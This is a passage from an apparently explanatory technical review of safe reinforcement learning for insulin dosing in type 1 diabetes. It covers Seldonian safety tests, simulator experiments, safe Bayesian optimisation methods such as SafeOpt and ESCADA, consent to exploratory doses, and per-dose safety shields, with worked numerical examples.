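Here θ₀ is the starting policy, θ is the new one and H is everything that happens in one day. The score r′ is separate from the reward the algorithm tries to maximise. In the simplest version, a day with hypoglycaemia scores −1 and any other day scores 0. If the starting policy causes hypoglycaemia on 20% of days and the new one on 12%, then g = −0.20 + 0.12 = −0.08, which is acceptable. If the new policy causes hypoglycaemia on 25% of days, g is +0.05 and the policy is harmful.

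Whoever sets up the algorithm can do so without knowing which settings cause a bad day, as long as they can recognise one. UMass' *AI Safety*, the researchers' plain-language account, describes a medical researcher looking through glucose traces and labelling those that fall below the threshold. It also explains that the requirement allows some error because an algorithm that had to guarantee no harm could never change anything.

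### Choosing a candidate and testing it

The usual Seldonian algorithm has four steps.

1. It splits the records at random into two parts, D₁ and D₂.
2. It searches D₁ for a candidate policy that has a high estimated return and also seems likely to pass the coming test.
3. It uses D₂ alone to compute an upper bound on the candidate's g, with confidence 1 − δ.
4. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the patient keeps the starting settings.

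The second step has to be conservative, because a candidate usually looks better on the data used to choose it than on new data. The general-purpose algorithm in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), a preprint of the 2019 paper, therefore doubles the margin predicted for the test. If the predicted margin is 1.0, a candidate has to clear the limit by 2.0 on D₁ before the algorithm proposes it.

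"No Solution Found" can mean that there are too few data, that δ is too small for the amount of data, or that no policy could meet the requirement, so it does not mean that the candidate is dangerous. The algorithm also cannot simply test its second choice on D₂, because each extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck.

The choice of bound strongly affects how often the algorithm finds a solution. In a regression problem with artificial data, the preprint's version using Hoeffding's inequality needed about 500,000 records to return a solution more than half the time. A version using Student's t needed about 1,500, and its error rate was still below 5%. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on a reasonable but false assumption, such as that an average is exactly normally distributed. Their diabetes algorithm is quasi-Seldonian because an exact bound tends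 to require more data than any patient could supply.

### Why the test needs its own data

A program that tests many unsafe policies may well pass one of them by luck. Picking the best-looking candidate and testing it on the same records carries the same risk. With 27 very slightly harmful candidates, independent estimates and δ = 0.05, the chosen one would pass 75% of the time on those records, but only about 5% of the time on new ones.

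The Seldonian Toolkit's developers saw a search exploit its data in this way. They first let their program choose any rectangular range of settings inside the physician's range, and it shrank the rectangle until only a few recorded days were left in it. A tiny range that contains only three good days has an excellent estimated return, regardless of how its settings would perform on other days. Penalising small ranges did not fully solve the problem, so the developers held the rectangle's area constant.

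An algorithm can avoid splitting the data if it has a short list of candidates fixed in advance. The preprint's diabetes algorithm has 27 candidates and tests each on all the records. It computes 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the starting policy, and allows each an error probability of 0.05/28, or about 0.0018, so the chance that any bound fails is at most 5%. With a large sample, this widens each margin from 1.64 standard errors to 2.91, or by 77%. Testing one candidate on half the records would widen the margin by 41%, but would leave only the other half for choosing the candidate.

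### The 2019 experiment

In the preprint, the patient was adult#003, a virtual adult in the licensed UVA/Padova simulator, who ate three meals a day of random size at random times. The physician specified a range of 8.5 to 11 g per unit for the carbohydrate ratio (CR) and 10 to 15 mg/dL per unit for the correction factor (CF), instead of a single value for each. The program drew a new pair from these ranges each day. For a 60 g meal, the carbohydrate part of the bolus could therefore be from 5.5 to 7.1 units.

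That modest range included both good and bad settings. A CR of 10 with a CF of 12.5 was close to the best available, while a CR of 8.5 with a CF of 10 caused frequent hypoglycaemia. Each of the 27 candidates was a smaller range covering a quarter of the original area. The algorithm had to find a candidate that had a better overall return and, with 95% confidence, did not worsen a separate score for low glucose.

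The comparison algorithm used importance sampling to estimate each candidate's return and chose the candidate with the highest estimate. It penalised low glucose in its reward but had no separate constraint and no safety test.

Over 200 trials, Thomas and colleagues found that the comparison algorithm often chose policies that increased low glucose. The Seldonian algorithm never chose such a policy, and it improved on the starting range with one to five months of data. If the trials were independent, zero failures in 200 suggests that the true failure rate for this patient and amount of data is below about 1.5%, well under the permitted 5%.

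In the preprint, the Seldonian algorithm that "never" returned a harmful policy used a model of the patient to make its estimates less noisy, combining it with the records in much the same way as the doubly robust method described earlier. The model was another virtual patient who responded similarly to adult#003. That patient's best settings would have caused adult#003 frequent hypoglycaemia, so the model was useless for choosing doses directly, but a clinic would seldom have even that close a match. Without the model, the algorithm sometimes returned harmful policies, though still well under 5% of the time.

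The preprint also estimates how much delay the test added. With about 75 days of data, the comparison algorithm was avoiding harmful choices at least 95% of the time. The Seldonian algorithm began returning solutions frequently at 100 to 150 days. Since the comparison algorithm's failures became rarer with more data, most of them probably came from noisy estimates rather than from a badly written reward. The test is therefore most useful in the first few months, when a learning algorithm has some data but too little to choose reliably.

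The test contributed to the algorithm's safety beyond what the physician's narrow range did, since Thomas and colleagues note that the comparison algorithm had to stay in the same range and still increased low glucose. The range nevertheless limited how large any mistake could be, and a clinic would be unwise to give it up because a test was in place.

### The Toolkit experiment

The later experiment from the Seldonian Toolkit is easier to follow in detail because its code is public. It uses simglucose to simulate adult#008, the less volatile adult mentioned earlier. The physician's range is 5 to 15 for CR and 15 to 25 for CF. Each new range is a square with one third of that area, so its sides are 10/√3, or about 5.8, instead of 10. CF affects this patient's results much more than CR does, whereas CR mattered more for adult#003. Such differences are the reason to learn from each patient's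 own records.

The program scores every glucose reading and averages over the day. As printed in the tutorial, the penalty for a reading G below 108 mg/dL is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ × (108 − G), which is about 0.000001 at 36 mg/dL. The code raises the bracket to the fifth power, giving

1.5 × 10⁻⁸ × 72⁵ = 29.0

The code must be right, since no policy could come close to the tutorial's limit of −5.4 under the printed formula. The fifth power penalizes deep lows far more than shallow ones. The table compares these penalties with those in the 2017 preprint, which used squares.

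| Glucose (mg/dL) | Preprint penalty | Toolkit penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 3.2 | 29.0 |
| 54 | 1.8 | 6.9 |
| 70 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 90 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 180 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 250 | 6.2 | 3.2 |

Both safety scores count only the penalties for glucose below 108 mg/dL. In the preprint's version, one hour at 54 mg/dL carries about the same penalty as nine hours at 90, a healthy level. A policy could therefore pass even if it replaced many harmless readings with a few dangerous ones. In the Toolkit's version, one hour at 54 carries the same penalty as 243 hours at 90, so that exchange is no longer a practical concern.

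The Toolkit's score has a different flaw. The code gives every reading after an early stop the worst score, here −29. It does the same to the low-glucose score, even when the day ended because glucose rose above 350 mg/dL. A policy that gave more insulin could therefore improve its low-glucose score by preventing some very high days, even if it caused more lows than before.

The limit came from 5,000 simulated days, nearly 14 years of treatment, with settings drawn from the physician's range. The average low-glucose score was −5.4, so the constraint is

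g(θ) = −5.4 − (average low-glucose score under θ) ≤ 0

The algorithm received up to 2,500 recorded days, with δ = 0.05, and kept half of them for the test.

The new range covers a third of the old area, so the new policy draws each pair of settings inside it three times as often as the old policy did. The evaluation therefore gives a recorded day a weight of 3 if its settings fall inside the new range and 0 if they fall outside. About a third of the days fall inside, so the average weight is about 1, as it should be.

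With 1,250 test days, a weighted daily score can lie anywhere from 3 × −29 = −87 to 0. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of

87 × √(ln 20 / (2 × 1,250)) = 87 × 0.0346 = 3.0

That is large compared with a limit of −5.4. Even with almost seven years of records, a candidate would need an estimated score of −2.4 or better to pass. A candidate estimated at −3 would fail, although −3 is far better than the limit.

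The Toolkit reduces the noise with a variant called importance sampling with unequal support. Since the program knows that the new range has exactly a third of the area, it can drop the days outside and average the roughly 417 days inside, each with a weight of 1. The daily score now ranges only from −29 to 0, and Hoeffding's margin falls to

29 × √(ln 20 / (2 × 417)) = 1.7

The candidate estimated at −3 would now pass.

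The developers ran 100 trials at each of ten amounts of data, from two or three days to 2,500, and checked every proposed range on 2,000 new simulated days. The algorithm began to return solutions with about 15 days of data but needed about 1,000 days, or nearly three years, to return one in every trial. None of its solutions violated the limit. The comparison algorithm, which had neither the constraint nor the test, still produced violations with up to 100 days of data. The two algorithms reached similar overall returns, which is unsurprising because low glucose accounted for most of the penalty in both scores. For the starting range, low glucose accounted for −5.4 of the overall score of −6.1.

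The solutions at 15 days are doubtful. With half the records held back for the test, it has seven or eight days of data, and only two or three of them fall inside the new range. Hoeffding's margin for three days is about 20, so even a perfect score would fail. The program must have used an approximate bound such as Student's t, which can be badly wrong with so few days. Suppose one day in five under the new range ends in a crash at the first reading, and the other days are nearly perfect. The true score is about −5.8, which violates the limit, but there is a 51% chance that three test days include no crash. If those days scored −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, Student's t would put the lower bound at about −0.4, and the range would pass easily.

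Zero violations in 100 trials at each amount of data supports a failure rate below about 3% for this patient. The comparison algorithm's failures show that harmful candidates existed, so the constraint and test probably removed some of them. But the result cannot show that a few days of data are enough to test a range that causes rare but severe harm. The tutorial says the approach is also effective for the simulator's other patients, but it reports no results for them.

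### An average over days, settings and data sets

The Toolkit's limit, like the limits on averages discussed earlier, can permit disastrous days. If 18% of days crashed at the first reading and the rest were perfect, the average score would be 0.18 × −29 = −5.2, and the policy would pass. A policy that held glucose at 58 mg/dL all day every day would also pass, with a score of −4.7.

The test also averages over settings. It evaluates a range of CR and CF values from which the calculator draws a new pair each day. It does not cover fixing the calculator at the centre of the approved range, which a physician might prefer because it sounds more cautious than random variation. If lows are common at the centre and rare near the edges, the range can pass even though its midpoint would fail.

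The probability 1 − δ is also easy to misread. Only the data are random in the requirement, and a particular returned policy is either harmful or not. "No Solution Found" counts as a success because it changes nothing. Suppose 100 patients each provide a month of records, and the algorithm returns no solution for 90 of them, a good policy for six and a harmful one for four. It has harmed 4% of patients, within the permitted 5%, but 40% of the policies it returned were harmful. A physician reviewing a proposed change would want to know the 40% figure. Misreading the probability is most dangerous when data are scarce and solutions rare, so reports of such experiments should also give the failure rate among returned policies.

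### No worse than a dangerous start

The baseline policy in the Toolkit experiment is poor. Its average low-glucose score is −5.4, which a patient would get by spending the whole day at about 57 mg/dL, although some of that score may come from days that ended with very high glucose. A range can meet the requirement of doing no worse than this policy and still be dangerous.

The requirement can instead use a fixed limit. The preprint by Thomas and colleagues describes a version that returns a policy only if the chance of an undesirable outcome is below a number chosen by the user, regardless of how the old policy performed. A clinic could set that number from the accepted goals for time below 54 mg/dL. The algorithm would then more often return no solution, and whenever that happened the patient would stay on the starting policy, even if it was the most dangerous option. A clinic using a fixed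 limit therefore also needs a fallback policy that it already knows is acceptable.

Comparing a new policy with the starting policy is also difficult in practice, because nobody has 5,000 days of records from which to measure the starting policy. The diabetes algorithm in the preprint therefore computes an upper bound on the starting policy's score and requires the new policy's lower bound to exceed it. If each estimate has a margin of 1.7, the new policy's estimated score must be more than 3.4 higher. This accounts for the uncertainty in both estimates, but it makes small improvements very hard to confirm.

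A more basic limitation is that the test protects the patient only when the policy changes, not while the data are being collected. To produce informative records, the patient has to spend months using settings drawn from the whole starting range, including the worst combinations. The Seldonian requirement does not limit episodes of low blood glucose during that time.

### Repeated tests

Clinicians commonly revise bolus settings every three to six months, so a useful algorithm would run many times. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh propose repeating their tested update to obtain a series of improvements. Each update has a probability of up to δ of making a harmful change, so the overall risk grows with each one. With two updates a year for five years and δ = 0.05, the chance of at least one harmful change could reach 40% if the errors are independent,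 and 50% if they are not.

Dividing the allowance fixes this. Ten updates with δ = 0.005 each have a total error probability of at most 5%. Hoeffding's margin grows with √ln(1/δ), so it becomes only about a third wider, and about 77% more data would bring it back to its original width. If the number of updates isn't known in advance, the algorithm can use 0.025 for the first, 0.0125 for the second, and keep halving. The total never exceeds 0.05, although by the tenth update the allowance is below 0.00005.

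If the fourth update wrongly accepts a worse policy, the harm may also persist, because the fifth update compares its candidate with that policy. Keeping the original limit for every update avoids a gradual decline, as long as the patient's original treatment remains a sensible standard.

### When the patient changes

All these tests assume that future days resemble the recorded ones. In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) make only the weaker assumption that a policy's performance changes smoothly over time. Their method, SPIN, tests forecasts of performance instead of past averages.

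Suppose importance sampling estimates that a candidate would have scored −2, −3, −4 and −5 in the last four months, while the existing policy scored −4 in each. The candidate's average is −3.5, so an ordinary test with enough data would accept it. But a straight line through its scores predicts −6 next month, worse than the existing policy. SPIN fits a trend to each policy's scores, using a flexible set of curves, and extends it to the date when the new policy would be in use. It accepts the candidate only if the lower bound on the candidate's forecast exceeds the upper bound on the existing policy's. Each bound gets half the error allowance.

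SPIN finds the bounds with the wild bootstrap, a method from economics. The program records how far each day's estimate lies from the fitted trend, flips the signs of these errors at random, adds them back to the trend and fits a new one. Repeating this many times shows how much the forecast could have differed by chance. The procedure keeps the days in order and allows some days' estimates to be much noisier than others, which is likely with importance weights. The bounds' coverage, meaning how often they contain the true value, approaches the stated level only as the number of days grows.

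Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on an open-source diabetes simulator in which the patient's insulin sensitivity varied over time. The existing policy was nearly the best for the patient at the start, like a doctor's well-chosen first prescription. They compared SPIN with a similar safety test that assumed sensitivity was constant. They varied how fast sensitivity changed and averaged results over 1,000 configurations of each algorithm, rather than reporting only the best one. The comparison test was safe when sensitivity was constant, but when it varied, that test failed far more often than the permitted 5%, while SPIN stayed near 5%. Average improvement was similar for both, because the comparison test's occasional better policies offset its harmful ones.

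They give exact failure rates for a second task, in which a program recommends products to a user with seasonal interests.

| Method | No change | Slow | Faster | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test assuming no change | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecasts with no safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The ordinary test did worst when change was slow. Rapid change makes the estimates vary so widely that the test finds too little evidence and keeps the old policy, whereas under slow change the estimates look steady while they become out of date. Clinicians therefore can't assume that the test remains safe when insulin sensitivity drifts gradually. The last row shows that forecasting alone did not prevent frequent failures.

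SPIN's assumptions do not always hold in diabetes. It assumes that a patient changes smoothly, but an infection can alter insulin needs within a day. It also assumes that past treatment does not affect how the patient changes, but repeated episodes of low blood sugar blunt a person's later warning symptoms. Encouragingly, SPIN still worked when the simulated patient broke the assumption of a regular trend to some extent. Chandak and colleagues warn that changes in a simulator may not match those in people. They also reused test data from one update to the next, and found the resulting error negligible compared with the error from assuming a stable patient.

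### From one patient to the next

A test on one person's records supports a change only for that person. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) presents algorithms that train on some decision problems and must be safe on new ones. For insulin dosing, each patient would be one such problem. The algorithms give probabilistic guarantees under several definitions of safety, provided that the new problems come from the same distribution as the training ones.

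The logic of separate test data applies to patients as well as days. If a developer tests a policy on 59 new patients drawn at random and it harms none of them, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that it harms fewer than 5% of patients. This uses the same calculation applied earlier to simglucose's ten adults.

The full UVA/Padova population has 100 adults. Training on half of them and finding no harm in the other half would support an upper limit of about 6% on the rate of harm. Kwon and colleagues trained each policy on a single virtual patient, so the drop in performance they found on unfamiliar patients does not contradict a guarantee that depends on sampling many patients.

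The condition about the distribution is harder to meet than the numerical one. A guarantee from tests on virtual patients applies only to other virtual patients from the same generator, not to real people. Testing on a random sample of future users would meet the condition, but it would mean giving the new policy to 59 of them before the guarantee exists.

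## Trying new doses on a real patient

A safety test requires records of the doses it assesses, so a patient has to take some doses before they can pass any test. The risk of these early trials depends on how much each dose differs from established treatment, how often doses change and what makes the trial stop.

### Ranges, steps and stopping rules

A physician can set a range that the program may not leave, as in the Toolkit experiment. A step limit then caps how much a dose can change at once. Suppose a person takes 6 units for a meal and has a correction factor (CF) of 20 mg/dL per unit. A 10% step adds 0.6 units and should lower glucose by a further 12 mg/dL, or by 24 if the person is twice as sensitive to insulin as the CF indicates. Ten such steps in a row would raise the dose to 15.6 units, so the range is still needed.

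The limits also have to cover the total insulin given over several hours. In *Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Basu, Kondrup and colleagues cap each dose for virtual adults at 2.5 units for safety, but their controller acts every nine minutes, so it could still deliver almost 17 units in an hour.

Changing one dose per meal, or one setting per day, gives insulin time to act and makes it easier to tell which change caused a low. Trying new doses at breakfast rather than bedtime also means the person is awake while the insulin works. However, learning is slow. If an extra half unit lowers average glucose by 10 mg/dL, but results at the same dose vary with a standard deviation of 20 mg/dL, it takes about 32 meals at each dose, or about two months at one such meal a day, before the difference is twice its standard error.

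A stopping rule specifies which events end the trial, such as one glucose reading below 54 mg/dL or two below 70, and the dose to which the patient returns. Clinicians should set the rule in advance, because someone who has seen promising results may find reasons to dismiss a low. If a dose causes lows at 20% of meals, a rule that stops at the first low has an 89% chance of ending the trial within ten meals. At 5% of meals, the chance is only 40%. The rule limits how many lows occur but not how severe the first one is, so each change in dose still has to be small.

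### One round of safe Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best setting in few trials by fitting a statistical model to the results so far. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, restricts the search to settings that the model predicts are safe. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe the procedure, which for insulin would run as follows:

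1. Start from one or more doses known to be safe.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the observed glucose results. This model gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every dose, with more uncertainty further from the doses already tried.
3. Compute a lower limit for each dose, equal to the estimate minus β standard deviations, and allow only doses whose limit is above the hypoglycaemia threshold.
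4. Among the allowed doses that might be best, or might show that further doses are safe, give the most uncertain one.
5. Add the result to the data and repeat.

Suppose the bolus calculator predicts a glucose of 130 mg/dL after a certain meal with 6 units, and 20 less for each extra unit. The model starts from this line, with a standard deviation s of 40 mg/dL around it. The person eats the meal four times with 6 units, and glucose averages 140, which is 10 above the prediction. Single results vary with a standard deviation of 10. For another dose d, the model gives

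estimate = calculator's prediction + c × ρ × 10

standard deviation = s × √(1 − c × ρ²)

Here ρ = exp(−(d − 6)²/32) measures how much we can learn about dose d from the results at 6 units, and c = 40²/(40² + 10²/4) = 0.985 accounts for variation between meals. At 7 units, ρ is 0.969, so the estimate is 110 + 9.5 = 119.5 and the standard deviation is 11.0. With β = 3, the lower limit is about 87.

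| Dose (units) | Estimate | Standard deviation | Lower limit | Lower limit after one meal with 7 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 140 | 5.0 | 125 | 125 |
| 6.5 | 130 | 7.0 | 109 | 112 |
| 7 | 120 | 11.0 | 87 | 93 |
| 7.5 | 109 | 15.2 | 64 | 72 |
| 8 | 99 | 19.3 | 41 | 51 |

With a threshold of 70 mg/dL, the program may try 7 units but not 7.5. The person takes 7 units, and their glucose measures 112. This is slightly lower than predicted, but it reduces the uncertainty enough to raise the lower limit on predicted glucose at 7.5 units to 72. The program may now try 7.5 units, but still not 8.

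### What the limit assumes

The limit applies to the average glucose after a dose, but glucose after any single meal varies around that average. If the true average after 7.5 units were 72 mg/dL, glucose would be below 70 after 42% of such meals. To keep that share under 2.5%, the designer would have to require an average of about 90 mg/dL.

The factor of 3 in the example is also a shortcut. Fiedler and colleagues found that every SafeOpt implementation they knew of used a similar shortcut, often a fixed factor of 2, 3 or 4, and so lost the theoretical guarantee. When they ran SafeOpt with such a shortcut on an artificial function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs tried at least one unsafe input.

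A valid factor is the sum of two parts. The first allows for noise, and the program can calculate it from the data. In the example it is about 3.2 for an error probability of 5%. The second is an upper bound on the response's norm. The norm grows with the size and roughness of the response's departure from the model's starting line. In the example, a norm of 1 means the true average response is never more than 40 mg/dL from the line, and a norm of 2 means it is never more than 80 mg/dL away. If the norm is at most 1, the factor is 4.2 and the lower limit at 7 units is 74 mg/dL, so the program may try that dose. If the norm could be 2, the limit drops to 63 mg/dL and the program must not try it. The program can't determine which bound is right from four meals with 6 units.

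*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that engineers currently cannot derive this bound from the knowledge they normally have, so they cannot ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proposes estimating the norm from data, erring on the high side, and gives a safety proof for the resulting algorithm.

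Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, LoSBO, bases safety on a limit on measurement error and a Lipschitz constant (here, the largest change in glucose that one unit can cause) instead of the norm. This suits insulin better, because clinicians already estimate the CF. If the error in a result of 140 mg/dL is at most 30, and one unit lowers glucose by at most 30, then (140 − 30 − 70)/30 = 1.3 extra units are safe with a lower limit of 70 mg/dL. But a long run that nobody logged could push both the error and the drop per unit past their limits on the same afternoon.

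### ESCADA

Demirel, Celik and Tekin (2021), in *ESCADA*, adapted safe Bayesian optimisation to mealtime boluses. Their algorithm aims for a target of 112.5 mg/dL and has to keep glucose between 70 and 180. It takes account of the meal's carbohydrate and the glucose level beforehand, so results from one meal inform the dose for another. From a dose d already known to be safe, it may move to a new dose d′ if

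lower limit at d − L × |d′ − d| ≥ 70, and

upper limit at d + L × |d′ − d| ≤ 180

where L is the Lipschitz constant. In the example, the limits at 6 units are 125 and 155. With L = 30, the first condition allows an increase of 1.8 units and the second only 0.8. Extra insulin does not raise glucose, so the second condition is stricter than it needs to be for increases.

ESCADA also explores less than SafeOpt. If the target lies within the confidence limits of at least one safe dose, ESCADA gives the safe dose whose estimate is closest to the target. Otherwise, it gives the safe dose with the most uncertain estimate. After the meal with 7 units, SafeOpt might try 7.5 to learn more, while ESCADA would stay at 7, where the estimate is 115.

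The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average response to every recommended dose lies within the range. It requires a safe starting dose for every combination of meal and glucose level, independent noise of known size and a known bound on the norm, from which L follows. A valid bound is difficult to find, which makes it hard to accept Demirel and colleagues' description of the smoothness assumption as mild. The response must also stay the same throughout, so the guarantee would no longer hold if insulin sensitivity changed.

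ESCADA was tested on simglucose's 30 virtual patients, with 30 different meals per patient and 15 consecutive doses per meal. The table shows glucose 150 minutes after eating.

| Method | Average glucose (mg/dL) | Share below 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned bolus calculator | 144.0 | 6.1% |
| ESCADA's dose selection without the safety rule | 121.7 | 1.8% |
| ESCADA, starting from the untuned calculator | 122.2 | 0.3% |
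| Tuned bolus calculator | 123.7 | 0.2% |
| ESCADA, starting from the tuned calculator | 116.1 | 0.07% |

The safety rule cut lows to about a sixth, even though the untuned calculator often supplied an unsafe starting dose. But a tuned calculator with no learning had slightly fewer lows than ESCADA did when it started poorly. The researchers tuned that calculator by hand for each virtual patient, which would take trials of its own in a clinic. The measurement time also makes every method look safer, because a low in the third hour would not count.

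In a smaller test, a clinical dietician and ESCADA each saw data on 20 past meals from five virtual adults and recommended doses for 20 new ones. ESCADA did clearly better than the calculator, and the dietician did slightly worse. Clinicians normally know far more about a patient than 20 rows of figures, so this test is weak evidence of how ESCADA would compare with ordinary care.

### Starting from what is already known

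Prior knowledge reduces the number of trials by narrowing the model's uncertainty before the first dose. If data from similar patients justified a starting standard deviation of 20 mg/dL instead of 40, the lower limit at 7.5 units would be 83 after the first four meals, and the program could skip the trial at 7. But the patient may respond differently from the others. If their glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, 7.5 units would bring the average of 140 down to 65.

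Daskalaki, Diem and Mougiakakou (2016), in *Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine*, start from the patient's own treatment. In their actor-critic algorithm, the actor changes the basal rate and the carbohydrate setting once a day, and the critic estimates how good or bad the long-run results will be. For the first four days, the patient stays on the physician's settings. The program uses those days to measure how strongly past insulin predicts glucose, which determines how sharply it initially reacts to high and low glucose.

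Each daily change is the average of a learned change and one set by a cautious fixed rule, plus random noise for exploration. If glucose fell below 70 mg/dL at any time that day, the rule reduces insulin, even if glucose was also high that day. The noise shrinks as control improves and grows after a day with lows, and it can raise or lower the dose. Suppose a day scores 0.3 for lows on the algorithm's scale of 0 to 1, and the learned change and the rule together would cut basal insulin by 5%. By the published formula, the noise has a standard deviation of 6.7%, so there is a 23% chance that the basal rate rises instead. Allowing only downward noise after a low would remove this risk.

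Daskalaki and colleagues compared the algorithm with fixed settings in 28 virtual patients from the UVA/Padova simulator, after excluding two children whose glucose fluctuated excessively. Carbohydrate estimates were wrong by up to 50%, and insulin sensitivity varied during the day. The table shows the share of time glucose was below 70 mg/dL.

| Group | Fixed settings | Learning, standard start | Learning, personalised start |
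|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 3.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Adolescents | 4.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Children | 19.5% | 3.1% | 1.4% |

Learning greatly reduced lows, and the personalised start helped children most. Adolescents had fewer lows but more high glucose, and their time in range fell from 82.7% to 77.8%. In a larger test on 100 virtual adults, time in range was 93.0% and time below range was 0.27%. That result excludes two adults whose glucose had dropped below 40 mg/dL on fixed settings. All these figures for the learning algorithm come from the last five days of a two-week run, so they exclude the first five days of learning, when exploration was riskiest.

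In *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Zhu, Li and colleagues instead began by training a neural network on the simulator's average patient, where it could explore freely. They then tuned a copy for each of 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual adolescents over 180 simulated days. The network multiplies the parts of the ordinary bolus formula by factors between 0.2 and 2. In a separate 90-day test, time in range was 80.9% with the network and 74.1% with the standard calculator on fixed settings in adults, and 61.6% and 54.9% in adolescents. The network also reduced time below range from 5.5% to 1.9% in adults and from 6.5% to 4.3% in adolescents.

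The safety constraint during personal tuning was weak, requiring factors above 1 when glucose was high and below 1 when it was low but not otherwise limiting their size. At 190 mg/dL, with a target of 108, a carbohydrate ratio of 10 and a CF of 20, the calculator gives 10.1 units for a 60 g meal, and doubling each part would give 20.2. Zhu and colleagues suggest using stricter constraints in a clinic. They did not test the population network without personal tuning or report how many lows occurred during the 180 days of tuning, so we can't tell how much the tuning helped the virtual patients or how much it harmed them along the way.

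Basu and colleagues use a more specific starting point, a glucose model copied from one earlier patient. They group simglucose's virtual patients by their response to a small insulin dose and choose the earlier patient from the new patient's group. The program updates the model with the new patient's data and uses it to simulate the next 45 minutes under various doses, so it needs less data from that patient.

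A model from the same group sped up learning for one virtual adult and helped another, who benefited little from a model from a different group. Each comparison used three training runs, and the researchers saw similar patterns in children and adolescents. They also compared the finished policy with PID control and fixed basal-bolus treatment in one virtual adult, one adolescent and one child. The learned policy kept the adult's glucose between 70 and 200 mg/dL for an average of 6.8 hours before it left that range, compared with about 3.5 hours for either alternative. This is a clear improvement, but 6.8 hours is still far too short for safe unattended control.

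Using this method on real patients would raise two further problems. First, matching a patient to a group requires giving them insulin without food at a glucose of 100 mg/dL, then waiting for glucose to reach 120. This is itself an experiment, and it could cause low blood glucose. Second, each source model learned from 10,000 simulated runs, far more data than any clinic has on one patient. Basu and colleagues checked a model against records from one real person, and it predicted the correct glucose zone 91% of the time. But it predicted only five minutes ahead, when glucose has usually hardly changed, so the result doesn't show that the model can predict the effect of a new dose.

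### Freezing the policy before use

Another option is to explore only in simulation and then freeze the policy. DPARC was developed this way (a later section covers its trial). A frozen policy adds no random doses, and every user gets the version that was tested. But the policy's first doses are still new to the patient, and it cannot learn from them.

Suppose a policy learned in a simulator where one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 20 mg/dL, but in a real patient one unit lowers it by 30. At a glucose of 188 mg/dL, the policy gives 4 units to reach 108, and the patient's glucose falls to 68. A fixed policy that sees CGM readings may cut later insulin that day, but it will give the same excessive dose in the same situation the next day. A controller that keeps learning could reduce the dose after the first low.

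In a comparison by Basu and colleagues, a policy moved unchanged from one virtual patient to another did well at first but fell behind policies that learned from the new patient. A frozen policy may therefore be the better choice for the first weeks. Clinicians could later replace it with an updated version that has passed a statistical safety test.

### Consent and ordinary dose changes

A clinician who raises a dinner bolus from 6 to 6.5 units because glucose runs high after dinner expects the new dose to be better for that patient. An exploring program may give 6.5 units even though it estimates that 6 would be better, because it is uncertain about 6.5. The patient then accepts a dose that will probably be slightly worse tonight in return for information that may help later. The distinction is not sharp, since clinicians also learn from each change. In the method of Daskalaki and colleagues,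 the fixed rule resembles ordinary adjustment and the random noise is exploration.

Agreeing to insulin pump treatment does not mean agreeing to exploratory doses. An adult would need to know the range of doses, the largest change in dose, how often lows are likely and what ends the trial, and should be able to return to the established dose at any time. For a young child, a parent has to decide. That decision is especially important because every low that ESCADA produced in its single-meal tests occurred in a virtual child, and none in a virtual adult or adolescent.

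It is better to tell patients which doses are exploratory, because they need to watch for low blood sugar. A patient who is worried about a dose may eat a snack, which would make the dose look safer than it was, so snacks should be recorded.

Random doses also make treatment harder to explain. Demirel and colleagues found a partly random version of ESCADA about as safe as the original, but they prefer the original because it always gives the same dose for the same history. However, that consistency makes its records, like those of commercial controllers, of little use for importance sampling.

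## Checking each dose before it is delivered

A policy can pass a statistical test on months of records and still propose a dangerous dose when the patient has just been for a run or the sensor reads too high. A shield is a separate check that blocks, penalises or changes a proposed dose before the pump delivers it. Some shields apply a few fixed rules, and others forecast how the dose will affect blood glucose.

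### Three simple rules

The simplest rule limits the size of a single dose. Another limits insulin on board, including the new dose, so that corrections cannot stack without limit. A third suspends insulin when glucose is below a threshold such as 70 mg/dL or, in the predictive version, when glucose is likely to fall below it soon.

Suppose a policy proposes 8 units for someone whose glucose is 160 mg/dL and falling by 1 mg/dL a minute. They have 3 units on board, a carbohydrate ratio (CR) of 10 and a correction factor (CF) of 20. A maximum dose of 6 units cuts the proposal to 6. A limit of 7 units on board then cuts it to 4, because 3 are already on board. The suspension rule allows the 4 units, because glucose is well above 70 and would fall only to 130 in half an hour at the present rate.

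This works well if the person is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate. Each gram raises glucose by about 2 mg/dL at these settings, so the meal adds 120 mg/dL, the 7 units on board lower it by 140 mg/dL, and glucose ends at 140 mg/dL. Without the meal, the same 7 units would take glucose down to 20 mg/dL.

A stricter rule could require that glucose stay above 70 even without food. It would allow (160 − 70)/20 = 4.5 units on board, so only 1.5 new units. After the 60 g meal, glucose would end at 190.

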